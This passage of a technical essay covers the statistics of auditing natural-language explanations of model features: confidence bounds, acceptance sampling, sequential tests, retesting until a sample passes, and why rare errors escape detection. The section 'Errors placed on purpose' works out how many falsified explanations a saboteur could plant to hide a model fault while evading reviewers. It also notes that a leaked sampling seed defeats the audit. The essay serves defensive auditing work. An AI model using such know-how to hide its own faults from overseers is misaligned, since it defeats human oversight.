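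They also warn against using a cautious bound as if it were the best estimate. An experimental blood test had given about 13,000 correct negative results when one author's newborn daughter tested positive for a rare disorder. Using the rule of three for the test's false alarm rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while using the average of their Bayesian distribution gave 5.3%. The first figure was lower because the rule of three gave a higher false alarm rate, which made a positive result weaker evidence of the disorder. In the same way, an auditor who uses an upper bound for a scorer's false alarm rate will underestimate how often the explanations the scorer flags are wrong.

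The confidence bound is a better headline figure than a Bayesian one for an audit that outsiders have to accept, because it doesn't depend on anyone's prior. An auditor who also reports a Bayesian figure should publish the prior with it.

### The conditions behind the bound

The bound applies to the whole dictionary only if every explanation in it could have been sampled. In Paulo and colleagues' study, 15% of the features in one dictionary were inactive. If an auditor leaves those features out and gets a bound of 1% for the rest, the error rate for the full dictionary could still be almost 16%, because all the omitted explanations could be wrong.

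The explanations must also be final before the draw. If developers know which ones reviewers will see, they can improve only those. Even honest corrections make the sample unrepresentative. If reviewers find three mistakes in 300 explanations and the developers fix them, the sample has no known mistakes left, but the frame has only three fewer than before. For NLAs, the auditor needs to store the texts before drawing the sample.

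In a separate experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, two of the researchers graded 22 reports by hand and adjusted an AI grader's instructions until it matched their judgments. They then froze the grader and used it on all the reports. This is a sensible way to build a grader, but the agreement on those 22 reports can't support a bound on its errors, because the researchers kept adjusting until they got it. They would need a fresh sample for that.

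The sample must be drawn at random. *SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a practical way to do this, used in a system that estimates how many database records meet a criterion. The system combines each record's identifier with a fixed seed, scrambles the result into a number with a hash function, and keeps the records with the 1,000 smallest numbers. Anyone with the list and the seed can reproduce the sample. The seed depends only on the query, so rerunning a query cannot produce a more favorable sample.

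An audit needs the same protection. If the true error rate is 1%, a sample of 300 has about a 5% chance of containing no errors, but an auditor who quietly draws up to ten samples has about a 40% chance of getting at least one with no errors. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026) uses upper bounds to check AI systems that read invoices and bank statements, and requires developers to fix the acceptance limits before anyone examines the results.

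Reviewers also have to finish the sample. Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues' system returns no estimate if part of a sample fails to load, because the part that did load might not be typical. Explanations that reviewers skip are probably harder to judge than average, and perhaps more often wrong. If reviewers skip ten of 300 explanations and find three mistakes among the rest, it is safest to count all thirteen as wrong, which raises the bound from 2.6% to 6.8%.

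Finally, the verdicts have to be correct. If reviewers miss some of the wrong explanations they read, the calculated bound will be too low.

The mistakes don't have to be independent or evenly spread. All the wrong explanations could be in a single layer of the model, or share a single cause, and the bound for the whole list would still hold, because the list is fixed and the randomness comes from drawing the sample. A surgeon who uses the rule of three to predict future operations, by contrast, has to assume that one patient's outcome doesn't affect another's.

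An auditor can count each explanation as a separate random choice only if they draw explanations individually. Suppose an auditor of NLA texts picks six transcripts at random and reviews 50 explanations from each. The auditor has reviewed 300 explanations but made only six random choices. If every explanation is wrong in 10% of the transcripts and none is wrong in the others, the auditor has a 53% chance of finding no mistakes. Lonkar similarly notes that pages from one document are not necessarily independent observations.

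### Convenient samples

The easiest samples to collect, such as the first few thousand explanations on the list, are usually not random. If the list runs layer by layer, the first 3,000 features in the Qwen set all come from the first of 64 layers, and a clean result guarantees nothing about the other 63. A list in another order may give a less lopsided sample, but the auditor would have to know that the order is unrelated to quality.

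Reviewers may also sample only from the features that activate most strongly. Explanations of these features may well be better than average, because explainers often work from a feature's strongest examples. Suppose 10,000 strongly active features have an error rate of 1%, and the other 90,000 in the frame have a rate of 10%. The overall rate is 9.1%. A sample of 300 from the strong group will contain about three mistakes, which gives a Clopper-Pearson upper bound of 2.6%. The arithmetic is correct, but the bound applies only to the 10,000 features that could have been drawn. A larger sample from the same group would bring the bound closer to 1%, making it even more misleading if applied to the whole frame.

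### A real case: 186 explanations

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an AI grader to decide whether each NLA explanation showed that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected a test. The hard part was separating explanations that refer directly to a test from those that only describe a task in a test-like format. To check the grader, two of the researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and found 97% agreement.

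Agreement of 97% on the 186 means five or six disagreements. If the 186 were a random sample, the upper bound on the disagreement rate would be about 6% (5.6% for five disagreements, 6.3% for six).

Where they report this result, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't explain how they chose the 186 explanations, and the choice could affect the result. *Why Calibrated BM25 Filtering Barely Reduced Context on LongMemEval* (2026), a study of a method for searching chat histories, includes a similar check of an automated grader. One human grader agreed with it on 91 of 98 answers (92.9%) in a random sample, and on 103 of 119 (86.6%) in a larger packet that also contained deliberately selected cases. If the 186 explanations included many borderline cases, the grader probably does better than 97% on ordinary ones, but it could do worse if most were obvious. The mix of answers also matters, because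 if only 3% of the explanations mentioned a test, a grader that never flagged anything would also reach 97%.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged any of 50 explanations from it, so small error rates on individual explanations could add up. As a more direct check, they applied the whole procedure to 50 transcripts of ordinary use from Anthropic's coding tool. It flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations, and the researchers took the resulting 4% as an approximate noise floor. But if the 50 were a random sample, the upper bound on the rate of flagged transcripts in ordinary use is 12%, so an evaluation with 6% of its transcripts flagged would not clearly stand out.

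Even perfect agreement on all 186 would be evidence about the grader, not the explanations. Zhang and Turner started one NLA from false descriptions, and nearly all of its claims were wrong, but two people and an AI system could grade its texts just as consistently.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues made prompts more realistic or pushed the model's internal state towards or away from awareness of a test. The share of flagged transcripts generally moved in the expected direction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, which is otherwise critical of the method, accepts that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. This evidence supports comparing groups of transcripts but doesn't give an error rate for single explanations.

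## How fast does the required sample grow?

Lowering the tolerated error rate increases the required sample much more than raising the confidence level does. Reducing the tolerated share of wrong explanations from 1% to 0.1% requires ten times as many reviews, while going from 95% to 99.9% confidence requires only 2.3 times as many. These figures assume the simplest plan, in which the sample passes only if reviewers find no mistakes in it.

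The sample size comes from the same equation as the bound for a clean sample, solved for n instead of p. The auditor chooses a tolerated error rate p and the largest acceptable chance α that a frame with this error rate produces a clean sample. The confidence level is 1 − α, and the required number of reviews is

n = ln(1/α) / −ln(1 − p),  or about  ln(1/α) / p

At a tolerated rate of 1%, every additional 230 or so clean reviews divide α by ten, so raising confidence takes few extra reviews. The tolerated rate is in the denominator of the sample-size formula, so dividing it by ten multiplies the whole sample by ten.

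| Tolerated error rate | 95% confidence | 99% confidence | 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 44 | 66 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 | 688 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 | 6,905 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million | about 6.9 million |

At five minutes per review, 299 reviews take 25 hours and 688 take 57. For a tolerated rate of 0.1%, the work rises to 250 hours at 95% confidence and 575 hours at 99.9%. Three million reviews would take one person about 125 working years and cover more than half of one Qwen set of 5.2 million features. Correcting for the set's finite size lowers the requirement to about 2.4 million reviews, or roughly a century of work.

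*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed method for deciding whether to deploy AI systems, gives the same 95% figures for 10%, 1% and 0.1%. Like Lonkar, Srivastava requires evaluators to set the threshold before testing, and he wants it based on their tolerance for risk. Otherwise an auditor with time for 299 reviews may decide that 1% is tolerable. He also treats a claim as unresolved, not refuted, if the upper bound is above the threshold. With a 1% threshold, one mistake in 299 reviews fails the audit because the upper bound is about 1.6%, but the true rate could easily be below 1%.

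### Failing a good set of explanations

Suppose the true error rate is 0.1%, a tenth of the allowed maximum. The plan that protects users from bad explanations would still reject this very good explainer 26% of the time, because the chance of finding at least one mistake in 299 reviews is 1 − 0.999²⁹⁹.

In *A Method of Sampling Inspection*, Dodge and Romig (1929) addressed this problem for factories, working out how to accept or reject a batch of parts from a random sample. This practice is now called acceptance sampling. They introduced the acceptance number, the largest number of defects a sample may contain and still pass. For each acceptance number, one sample size gives the required protection against bad batches, so inspectors can choose among many plans that give the same protection.

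In Dodge and Romig's example, each batch has 1,000 pieces, normally with 1% defective, and the inspector wants at most a 10% chance of accepting a batch with 5% defective. A sample of about 44 with no defects allowed would meet that limit, but it would fail 36% of normal batches. Because the inspector must check every piece in a failed batch, the average would rise to about 385 pieces checked per batch. They recommended a sample of 130 with up to three defects allowed, which lowers the average to 164.

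According to the textbook *Statistical Quality Control*, people often allowed no defects in a sample because they wrongly believed a flawless sample meant a flawless batch. In one plan the book describes, five items are checked from each batch of 50, and the batch is rejected if any of them is defective. When 4% of the items were defective on average, the plan rejected 18.5% of the batches, and 3.6% of the items in the accepted batches were still defective.

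A plan therefore has two risks. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls the chance of passing a batch with an unacceptable defect rate the consumer's risk, and the chance of failing a batch with an acceptable rate the producer's risk. Typical values for each run from 1% to 20%. The operating characteristic curve shows both, by plotting the chance of passing against the true error rate. These are points on the curves for three plans:

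| True error rate | 299 reviews, no mistakes allowed | 473 reviews, 1 allowed | 628 reviews, 2 allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74% | 92% | 97% |
| 0.2% | 55% | 76% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 22% | 32% | 39% |
| 1% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

All three plans support the claim, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 1%. The largest plan takes about twice as many reviews as the smallest, but it cuts the chance of failing a frame with a 0.1% error rate from 26% to 3%.

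Reviewing more items does not automatically reduce both the risk of accepting a bad batch and the risk of rejecting a good one. In an example from Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on Acceptance Testing* (2016), a plan that checks 100 items and allows one defect accepts 8.7% of batches with a 4% defect rate and rejects 26.4% of batches with a 1% rate. Checking 200 items and allowing two defects lowers the risk of accepting a bad batch to about 1.3% but raises the risk of rejecting a good one to 32.3%. Both plans allow defects in at most 1% of the sample, which is the same as a good batch's defect rate, so a good batch can easily fail by chance. A better cut-off lies between the acceptable and unacceptable rates.

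The required sample grows quickly as those two rates get closer together. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, gives a formula for testing systems such as obstacle detectors on trains. If the tolerated rate is q, the expected true rate is p, and both risks are 5%, the formula is

n = 1.645² × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q)))² / (q − p)²

For a tolerated rate of 1% and a true rate of 0.5%, the required sample is about 3,100, or 260 hours of review. For a tolerated rate of 10% and a true rate of 5%, it is about 290, and the plan allows 20 mistakes. The second plan suits today's explainers much better, since published error rates start at several percent.

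### Estimating the error rate

NIST's *What is Acceptance Sampling?* stresses that the purpose of these plans is to decide whether a batch is acceptable, not to estimate its quality. An auditor who wants to publish an accurate error rate needs a different calculation. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the observed rate p̂ differs from the true rate p by d or more:

P(|p̂ − p| ≥ d) ≤ 2 exp(−2nd²),  so  n = ln(2/α) / (2d²)

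Estimating a rate to within one percentage point at 95% confidence takes about 18,400 reviews. This is more than sixty times the 299 clean reviews needed to rule out rates above 1%, and would take one reviewer about nine months. Narrowing the margin to half a percentage point quadruples the sample to about 74,000.

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any error rate, so it has to allow for the hardest case. The results of a random sample vary most when half of the explanations are wrong, and much less when nearly all are right. The variance of a single verdict is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at an error rate of 50% but only 0.0475 at 5%. If the auditor roughly knows p, the usual approximation is

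n = 1.96² × p(1 − p) / d²

At an error rate of 5%, this gives about 1,800 reviews for a margin of one percentage point, a tenth of Hoeffding's figure. Claims about themes in natural language autoencoder texts would need about 8,900 reviews for the same margin, because 36% of them were wrong in Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' test.

Like the textbook formula for the upper bound, this approximation is unreliable when the sample contains only a few mistakes. At an error rate of 1%, the formula gives a sample size of 380 reviews. But if four of the 380 are wrong, the exact two-sided 95% interval runs from 0.3% to 2.7%, and its upper end is well outside the intended margin of one percentage point. The auditor also has to guess p before starting, perhaps from a pilot sample. If the guess is 5% and the true rate is 10%, then 1,800 reviews give a margin of about 1.4 percentage points instead of one.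 This does little harm as long as the auditor reports the margin actually achieved.

### Stopping early

Reviewers can stop as soon as the number of mistakes exceeds the acceptance number, because the remaining reviews cannot change the verdict. If the true mistake rate is 5%, a frame tested under the plan that allows two mistakes in 628 reviews will usually fail after about 60 reviews, when reviewers find the third mistake. Stopping early to pass a good frame requires more care.

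Abraham Wald developed a method for this during the Second World War. As Coleman, in *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*, recounts, it grew out of a problem that Friedman and W. Allen Wallis met as government analysts at Columbia University. Wald (1945), in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*, published the theory. The auditor names a good error rate p₀ and a bad one p₁, then compares how well each explains the results so far. After n reviews with x mistakes, the likelihood ratio is

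Λ = (p₁/p₀)ˣ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ˣ

Suppose p₀ is 0.1% and p₁ is 1%. Each wrong explanation multiplies Λ by ten, and each correct one lowers it by 0.9%. If both risks are 5%, the frame fails once Λ reaches 19 and passes once Λ falls to 1/19. While Λ is between those limits, the auditor keeps drawing explanations.

A sample with no mistakes passes after 326 reviews. One mistake raises this to 581, and two raise it to 837, but the frame fails if both come in the first 185 reviews. On average, the audit takes a little over 400 reviews if the true mistake rate is 0.1%, around 250 if it is 1%, and about 40 if it is 5%. The smallest fixed-size plan that keeps both risks within 5% needs 628 reviews.

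Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with the same two risks needs fewer reviews on average when the true rate is p₀ or p₁. A particular audit can still take longer than the fixed plan, as the figure of 837 shows. NIST lists the extra complexity and unpredictable workload as drawbacks. Double sampling is a compromise in which the first sample leads to a pass, a fail or a second sample. If there is a second sample, the auditor decides on the combined results. Auditors who want a ready-made sequential plan can use ISO's *Sequential sampling plans for inspection by attributes* (2006), a standard that covers data and records. It also allows for a single large batch, provided the expected share of faulty items is well below 10%.

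Auditors can't get the same benefit by extending a fixed plan whenever it fails. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns about this for tests that developers repeat as human labels arrive. Suppose an auditor plans 299 reviews with no mistakes allowed, finds one, and continues to 473 because that plan allows one. After a second mistake, the auditor continues to 628, where the plan allows two. Each plan alone has a 5% chance of passing a frame with a 1% error rate, but extending the review this way raises the chance to 9.3%.

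Some newer methods let the auditor stop at any time for any reason, but they can be very inefficient for low error rates. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a version of Hoeffding's inequality that holds at every sample size simultaneously:

margin = √(ln(2 log₂(2n)/δ) / (2n))

Here δ is 5% for 95% confidence. Even if reviewers never find a mistake, they need about 32,000 reviews before the margin falls to 1%. Like the ordinary Hoeffding calculation, this one does not use the low variance when mistakes are rare. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) similarly reports that its certified rule for deciding when to stop asking a model the same question could not stop before 53 answers, even if all of them agreed, while the budget was 20 answers. Wald's test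 is more practical here because it is designed around two specific low rates.

### Repairing and retesting until a sample passes

After a failed audit, developers will probably improve the explainer, generate new explanations and ask for another audit. At the price Paulo and colleagues reported, new explanations for 5.2 million features would cost about $1,000, so little would discourage them from trying many times.

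Suppose each version has an error rate of 1%, and each audit has a 5% chance of passing it. The chance that at least one of ten versions passes is about 40%, the same as for an auditor who quietly draws ten samples from one frame. *Conformance as a Distribution* (2026) gives the general formula for repeated certification, 1 − (1 − α)ᵘ, where α is the chance of passing each attempt and u is the number of attempts. The result approaches 100% as u grows. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) shows that a higher confidence level only delays the problem for AI systems that developers keep updating. At 99.5% confidence, the chance reaches nearly 40% after about 100 attempts.

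*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) simulated a developer with 100 candidate models, all slightly worse than the permitted limit. When the developer could release any candidate that passed a test with a 5% error risk, 97.5% of the runs ended in a harmful release. Dividing the 5% by the number of candidates lowered that share to 3.0%.

The 40% figure is a worst case that applies only if the repairs never bring the error rate below 1%. If they do, a later pass is correct. If every version has an error rate of 2%, the 299-review plan passes each one 0.24% of the time, and ten attempts produce a wrong pass 2.4% of the time. Wrong passes are most likely for explainers with error rates only slightly above 1%, where they also do the least harm.

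Drug makers call the most blatant version of this "testing into compliance", which BioPharm International describes as testing a batch repeatedly until one sample meets the specification, then accepting the batch on that single result. Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) reports that the US drug regulator issued guidance partly to stop this practice. The regulator objected to retesting without properly investigating the first failure.

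If nobody has changed the explanations, the auditor should combine the samples. Two mistakes in the first 299 reviews and none in the next 299 make two in 598, which gives an upper bound of 1.05%. The frame narrowly fails, even though the second sample alone would have passed.

If the developers have changed the explanations, the old verdicts don't apply to the new set. Srivastava treats every repair as a new claim that needs its own evidence. The auditor should draw a fresh sample and make each test stricter, so that the chances of a wrong pass add up to no more than 5% over all attempts. If there will be at most ten attempts, the auditor can allow 0.5% for each, which requires 528 clean reviews per attempt instead of 299.

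The number of attempts is often unknown. *Conformance as a Distribution* describes halving the allowance each time, with 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and so on. *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity* (2026) uses a schedule that shrinks more slowly in the long run, giving attempt j a share of 1/(j(j + 1)) of the total. These shares (1/2, 1/6, 1/12 and so on) add up to less than 1 however many attempts there are.

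| Attempt | Clean reviews needed, halving | Clean reviews needed, slower schedule |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 368 | 368 |
| 2 | 437 | 477 |
| 3 | 505 | 546 |
| 5 | 643 | 637 |
| 10 | 988 | 766 |

These samples stay manageable because the required number of reviews grows only with the logarithm of 1/α. Even the tenth attempt on the slower schedule requires 2.6 times as many reviews as an ordinary audit. The slower schedule is the better choice if developers may need five or more attempts.

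However, a rule that allows no mistakes becomes stricter as the sample grows. With 988 reviews, it would fail a frame with an error rate of 0.1% about 63% of the time. Later attempts therefore need to allow at least one mistake, which requires an even larger sample. The auditor should set the whole schedule before the first audit and count every attempt, including any that the developers abandon after seeing early mistakes.

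## Why do rare misexplained components escape detection?

Reviewers can catch a wrong explanation only if it is in their sample, so a handful of wrong explanations among a million will usually escape any sample that people have time to read. A few thousand reviews can support an auditor's claim that few explanations are wrong, since that claim is about a rate, but sampling hardly supports the claim that none of the dangerous explanations is wrong, which is about particular components.

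Suppose ten of a model's features are active when it is about to mislead a user, and the explainer has described all ten as something harmless. If reviewers sample from a million explanations, those ten make up 0.001% of the total. The overall error rate could be very low, yet anyone who searched the explanations for signs of deception would miss those ten features.

### What a 5% review detects

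When reviewers check n of N explanations, any particular wrong one has a chance of n/N of being in the sample and 1 − n/N of staying out. If D explanations are wrong, all of them stay out with a probability of about (1 − n/N)ᴰ. The chance that the sample contains at least one is therefore

P ≈ 1 − (1 − n/N)ᴰ

The approximation is very close when D is small compared with N. It gives the chance of drawing a wrong explanation, so the figures below assume that reviewers recognise every wrong explanation they draw.

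Barez and colleagues give the example of reviewing 5% of explanations. For a million explanations, that means checking 50,000, or about two years of work for one person. If only one explanation is wrong, the review has a 5% chance of finding it. If ten are wrong, the chance of finding at least one is 40%, and it reaches 95% only when at least 59 are wrong.

| Wrong explanations in a million | Chance that 2,995 reviews find any | Chance that 50,000 reviews find any | Reviews needed for a 95% chance |
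|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 5% | 950,000 |
| 10 | 3% | 40% | 259,000 |
| 59 | 16% | 95% | 49,500 |
| 100 | 26% | 99.4% | 29,500 |
| 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | 2,990 |

If reviewers find no errors in a random sample of 2,995 explanations, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, an error rate above 0.1%, or 1,000 wrong explanations in a million. But if ten of the million explanations contain dangerous errors, a sample of that size would miss all ten 97% of the time.

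When the number of wrong explanations is fixed, a larger frame requires proportionally more reviews to find one, even though frame size hardly affects a bound on the error rate. If ten explanations are wrong, reviewers have to read about 26% of the frame for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. In one Qwen set of 5.2 million features, that is more than 1.3 million reviews.

Reviewers are much less likely to see all ten misexplained components than to see one. The chance that the sample includes all ten is about (n/N)¹⁰, which reaches 95% only when reviewers have read 99.5% of the frame.

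Finding one of the ten dangerous mistakes could still be valuable if it led reviewers to search for others like it. But today's explainers make so many ordinary mistakes that a reviewer who marks one of the ten as wrong may well record it as just another bad description and move on. If 5% of a million explanations are wrong, a 5% review finds about 2,500 mistakes, and on average only 0.5 of them are among the ten.

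### Errors placed on purpose

Someone could also plant wrong explanations deliberately. A developer might rewrite a few descriptions to hide a fault in a model, or an attacker might tamper with the explainer. The formula still holds because every explanation is equally likely to be in the sample, so placing the errors in the last layer or among features that look uninteresting doesn't make them less likely to be checked.

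The saboteur may need only a few errors. At a 10% risk of discovery, the saboteur could plant 35 wrong explanations in a million if reviewers check 2,995, and two if they check 50,000. At a 50% risk, the numbers rise to 231 and 13. These figures assume that the audit fails if reviewers find a single mistake. A plan with a higher acceptance number would let the saboteur plant more errors at the same risk.

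The formula fails completely if the saboteur knows which explanations reviewers will see. Anyone who learns the seed for the random draw early can work out the sample and put the errors elsewhere, so the auditor should choose the seed only after locking the full set of explanations.

### How nuclear inspectors sample

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have dealt with deliberate falsification for decades. They check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, partly by comparing what plants declare with what is there. They can't measure every container, and a plant that secretly removed material could go on declaring the emptied containers as full.

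In its *Safeguards Technical Manual*, the IAEA (1982) gives the number of containers to check as

n = N × (1 − β^(x/M))

where M is the amount of missing material that inspectors want to detect, x is the average amount per container, and β is the chance they accept of missing it. Since M/x is the number of containers a diverter has to empty, this is the formula for D wrong explanations, solved for n. It is accurate enough in practice: according to *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation*, it asks for at most three checks too many in cases relevant to inspections.

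One of the manual's examples has 12,000 containers with 20 kg of uranium each. Removing 1,500 kg means emptying 75 of them. Checking 470 containers at random, only 4% of the total, gives a 95% chance of finding at least one of the empty ones.

A diverter doesn't improve the odds of escaping detection by taking a little from each part of the plant. The manual's example is a plant with 67,730 items in seven groups. Inspectors choose each group's sample size as if the whole 1,500 kg would come from that group, which takes 994 checks in total. If a share s of the missing material comes from one group, the inspectors miss that part with probability βˢ. The shares add up to 1, so multiplying these probabilities gives β, the same chance of missing the theft as if it all came from one group. The manual also treats the problem as a game in which the diverter chooses the best possible plan. The answer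 is nearly the same, with 479 checks instead of 470 in the first group.

Spot-checks can detect the diversion of nuclear material because a weapon requires a minimum amount. *IAEA Sampling Plan* (Geist, 2017), a Los Alamos National Laboratory training guide, lists the amounts inspectors look for, such as 8 kg of plutonium or 75 kg of uranium-235 in low-enriched uranium. In its example, a power plant has 100 fuel assemblies with 5.2 kg of uranium-235 each. Someone diverting enough for a weapon would have to replace 15 of them with dummies, and five random checks are enough for a 50% chance of detection. If one assembly were enough for a weapon, inspectors would need 50 checks for the same chance.

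The minimum number of misexplained components needed to hide something dangerous in a model is unknown. It may be many or only one, so an auditor who can't justify assuming a larger number has to plan for one.

Even in nuclear safeguards, detection becomes difficult when a few items hold nearly enough material. *Multi-stratum Detection Probability Calculations for IAEA Safeguards* (Bevill, Krieger and colleagues, 2021) analyzes an invented but realistic enrichment plant where a cylinder of enriched uranium holds 60 kg of uranium-235 and a diverter needs 75 kg or an equivalent mix of materials. The diverter's best plan is to take almost everything from one enriched cylinder and the rest from depleted uranium. Inspectors measure 44 of the 500 enriched cylinders, so they have an 8.8% chance of finding the emptied one. Their overall chance of detecting the diversion is 11.2%.

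Inspectors do not always aim for a 95% chance of detection. The IAEA's glossary gives 20%, 50% and 90% as common targets. Low targets can make sense because, as Bevill and colleagues explain, safeguards are also meant to deter diversion through the risk of early detection. A government may well decide that a 50% chance of exposure is too high. The risk of detection might also deter a developer from falsifying explanations, but it does not prevent an explainer's accidental mistakes.

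### The same barrier in software testing

Engineers ran into a similar limit when computers took over critical jobs in aircraft. A common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that even this rate leaves about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

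Testing can't show that a system has only a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Two NASA researchers, Butler and Finelli, considered such a system in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). A single copy would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure, and even with 10,000 copies running at once, the average wait would be 114 years.

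They also examined whether engineers could fix bugs as they appeared and predict the final reliability from the trend. In one program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% to less than 0.1% over the first six bugs. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to meet the requirement, and finding the last one alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

Littlewood and Strigini explain that the faults causing the most failures in a program tend to appear first, so each later fault takes longer to find and removing it improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running.

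An auditor of explanations has one advantage because the list is finite. Reading a million explanations would be expensive, but a team of 500 people could do it in about a month, whereas nobody can test software for a million years.

Looking back in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini stress that they never proposed a fixed numerical limit on what software testing can show. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can afford. Cheaper computers have since made much longer tests feasible, but the doubt then is whether the procedure that marks each answer right or wrong can be trusted. A developer who had AI systems review all million explanations would have the same doubt about the AI systems' judgments.

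Strigini (2025) adds in workshop slides that a formal argument may show one claim to be outlandish while a similar but more modest claim can be proved. If a review of 5% of a million explanations finds no errors, it supports the claim, at 95% confidence, that fewer than 60 of the million are wrong. An auditor can report this impressive result without suggesting that none are wrong.

### Can other evidence close the gap?

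Before drawing a sample, auditors usually have some evidence about the explainer, such as how it was trained or how well it did on earlier models, and this could justify some confidence in it. Littlewood and Strigini accept that combining different kinds of evidence supports stronger claims about software, but conclude that the improvement is too small to solve the problem.

Bayes' rule shows why for explanations. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a frame of a million contains no dangerous errors and a 50% chance that it contains ten. A clean 5% review would happen 100% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second:

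0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 63%

Two years of reviewing raise the auditor's confidence from 50% to 63%. A clean sample of 2,995 raises it only to 51%. For an auditor who starts at 90%, the 5% review raises confidence to 94%. Nearly all of the final confidence comes from the auditor's prior belief.

The belief that no dangerous explanation is wrong therefore needs good evidence of its own. In 2011, Littlewood and Strigini suggested treating good engineering practice as evidence that a system has no faults, instead of evidence for a particular failure rate. That approach fits this belief, but they also complained that hardly anyone collects the necessary data, such as how often a property that engineers have "proved" turns out to be false. The equivalent for explainers, which doesn't seem to exist, would be a record of how often a set of explanations that seemed sound later turned out to hide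 something dangerous.

Reviewers could grade each explanation from 0 to 100 instead of marking it right or wrong. A statistician could then fit a curve to the grades and estimate how many explanations fall in the worst range. This could work if dangerous errors were an extreme form of ordinary ones, for example if explanations became steadily vaguer until they were useless.

There is little reason to expect a curve fitted to the grades in a sample to predict rare errors. Littlewood and Strigini warn that software failures come from specific, non-obvious combinations of events rather than from too much of some measurable stress. Explanations can fail in a similar way. An explanation of the GPT-2 neuron that was active on "2000" but not on "2001" could score almost perfectly and still be wrong. A sample of 2,995 also has a 97% chance of containing none of ten dangerous errors. When it contains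 none, the grades are the same as if the errors did not exist, so no curve fitted to those grades can reveal them.

Butler and Finelli give an example of this danger. Engineers sometimes have separate teams write several versions of a program, hoping the versions will not fail at the same time. If each version fails once in 100,000 hours and the failures are independent, two particular versions fail together about once in ten billion hours. Suppose they actually fail together once in ten million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably see no joint failure, and the engineers might conclude that the versions are independent. Their estimate of the system's failure rate would then be too low by a factor of several hundred.

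Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. They could see this only because the programs were fairly unreliable, averaging seven failures per 10,000 inputs. With highly reliable programs, they would have had no joint failures to count.

### Proving most cases and sampling the rest

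A more promising approach is to settle most cases by proof and have reviewers sample only the rest. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (Ray and Thakkar, 2026) does this for software. In one example, a safety monitor can fail only on inputs of 50 or more, which make up 0.57% of its inputs in use. The paper's solver, a program that proves statements about other programs, can't determine whether the monitor fails on those inputs because that depends on a condition too complicated for it to analyze.

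One solver call proves that the monitor is safe on every input below 50, which covers 99.43% of cases without any sampling. The remaining tests all use inputs of 50 or more, where each test is 176 times as informative as one on an ordinary input. In Ray and Thakkar's experiments on programs with rare, concentrated failures, the combined method needed up to a hundred times fewer runs than plain sampling.

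The same reduction would apply to explanations. If proof settles all but a share w of a frame of N explanations, every remaining error is among the other wN. Reviewers need to read the same fraction of this shorter list to have the same chance of finding an error, so the number of reviews is multiplied by w. If w is 0.57%, a frame of a million leaves 5,700 explanations to check. A 95% chance of seeing at least one of ten errors then takes about 1,500 reviews instead of 259,000. One person could also read all 5,700 in about three months, which makes it realistic to claim that there are no errors.

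Hardly any explanations can be proved right. A computer could confirm that a feature is active only on the token "2000" in a particular collection of texts, because it can check every token. An explanation such as "words describing round or circular shapes" is too loose to check this way, so someone has to judge which words count.

A very accurate automated check can't replace proof, because it can still clear wrong explanations. If one in 100,000 of the explanations it clears is wrong, about ten of the 994,300 it has cleared are wrong, and no reviewer will look at them. Ray and Thakkar avoid this by treating a group of inputs as settled only once the solver has proved the result for the whole group. Anything still unresolved adds to the margin of error they report.

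### Kinds of error that nobody has seen

A sample may contain ordinary mistakes but none of a particular kind that concerns the auditor, such as a harmful feature with a harmless description. If the auditor named that kind in advance, the rule of three applies, so at 95% confidence the error affects at most 3/n of all the explanations, where n is the number sampled.

With a long list of possible kinds, the rule is too optimistic, because at least one fairly common kind may be missing from the sample by luck. Colombi, Beraha and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design*, study how common the most frequent unseen kind could be. For a list of M kinds and a risk of α, a simple upper bound is

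ln(M/α) / n

With 20 kinds and 2,995 reviews, the bound is 0.2% at 95% confidence, compared with 0.1% for a single kind. A list of 1,000 kinds raises it only to 0.33%, because the bound grows with the logarithm of M, the number of kinds.

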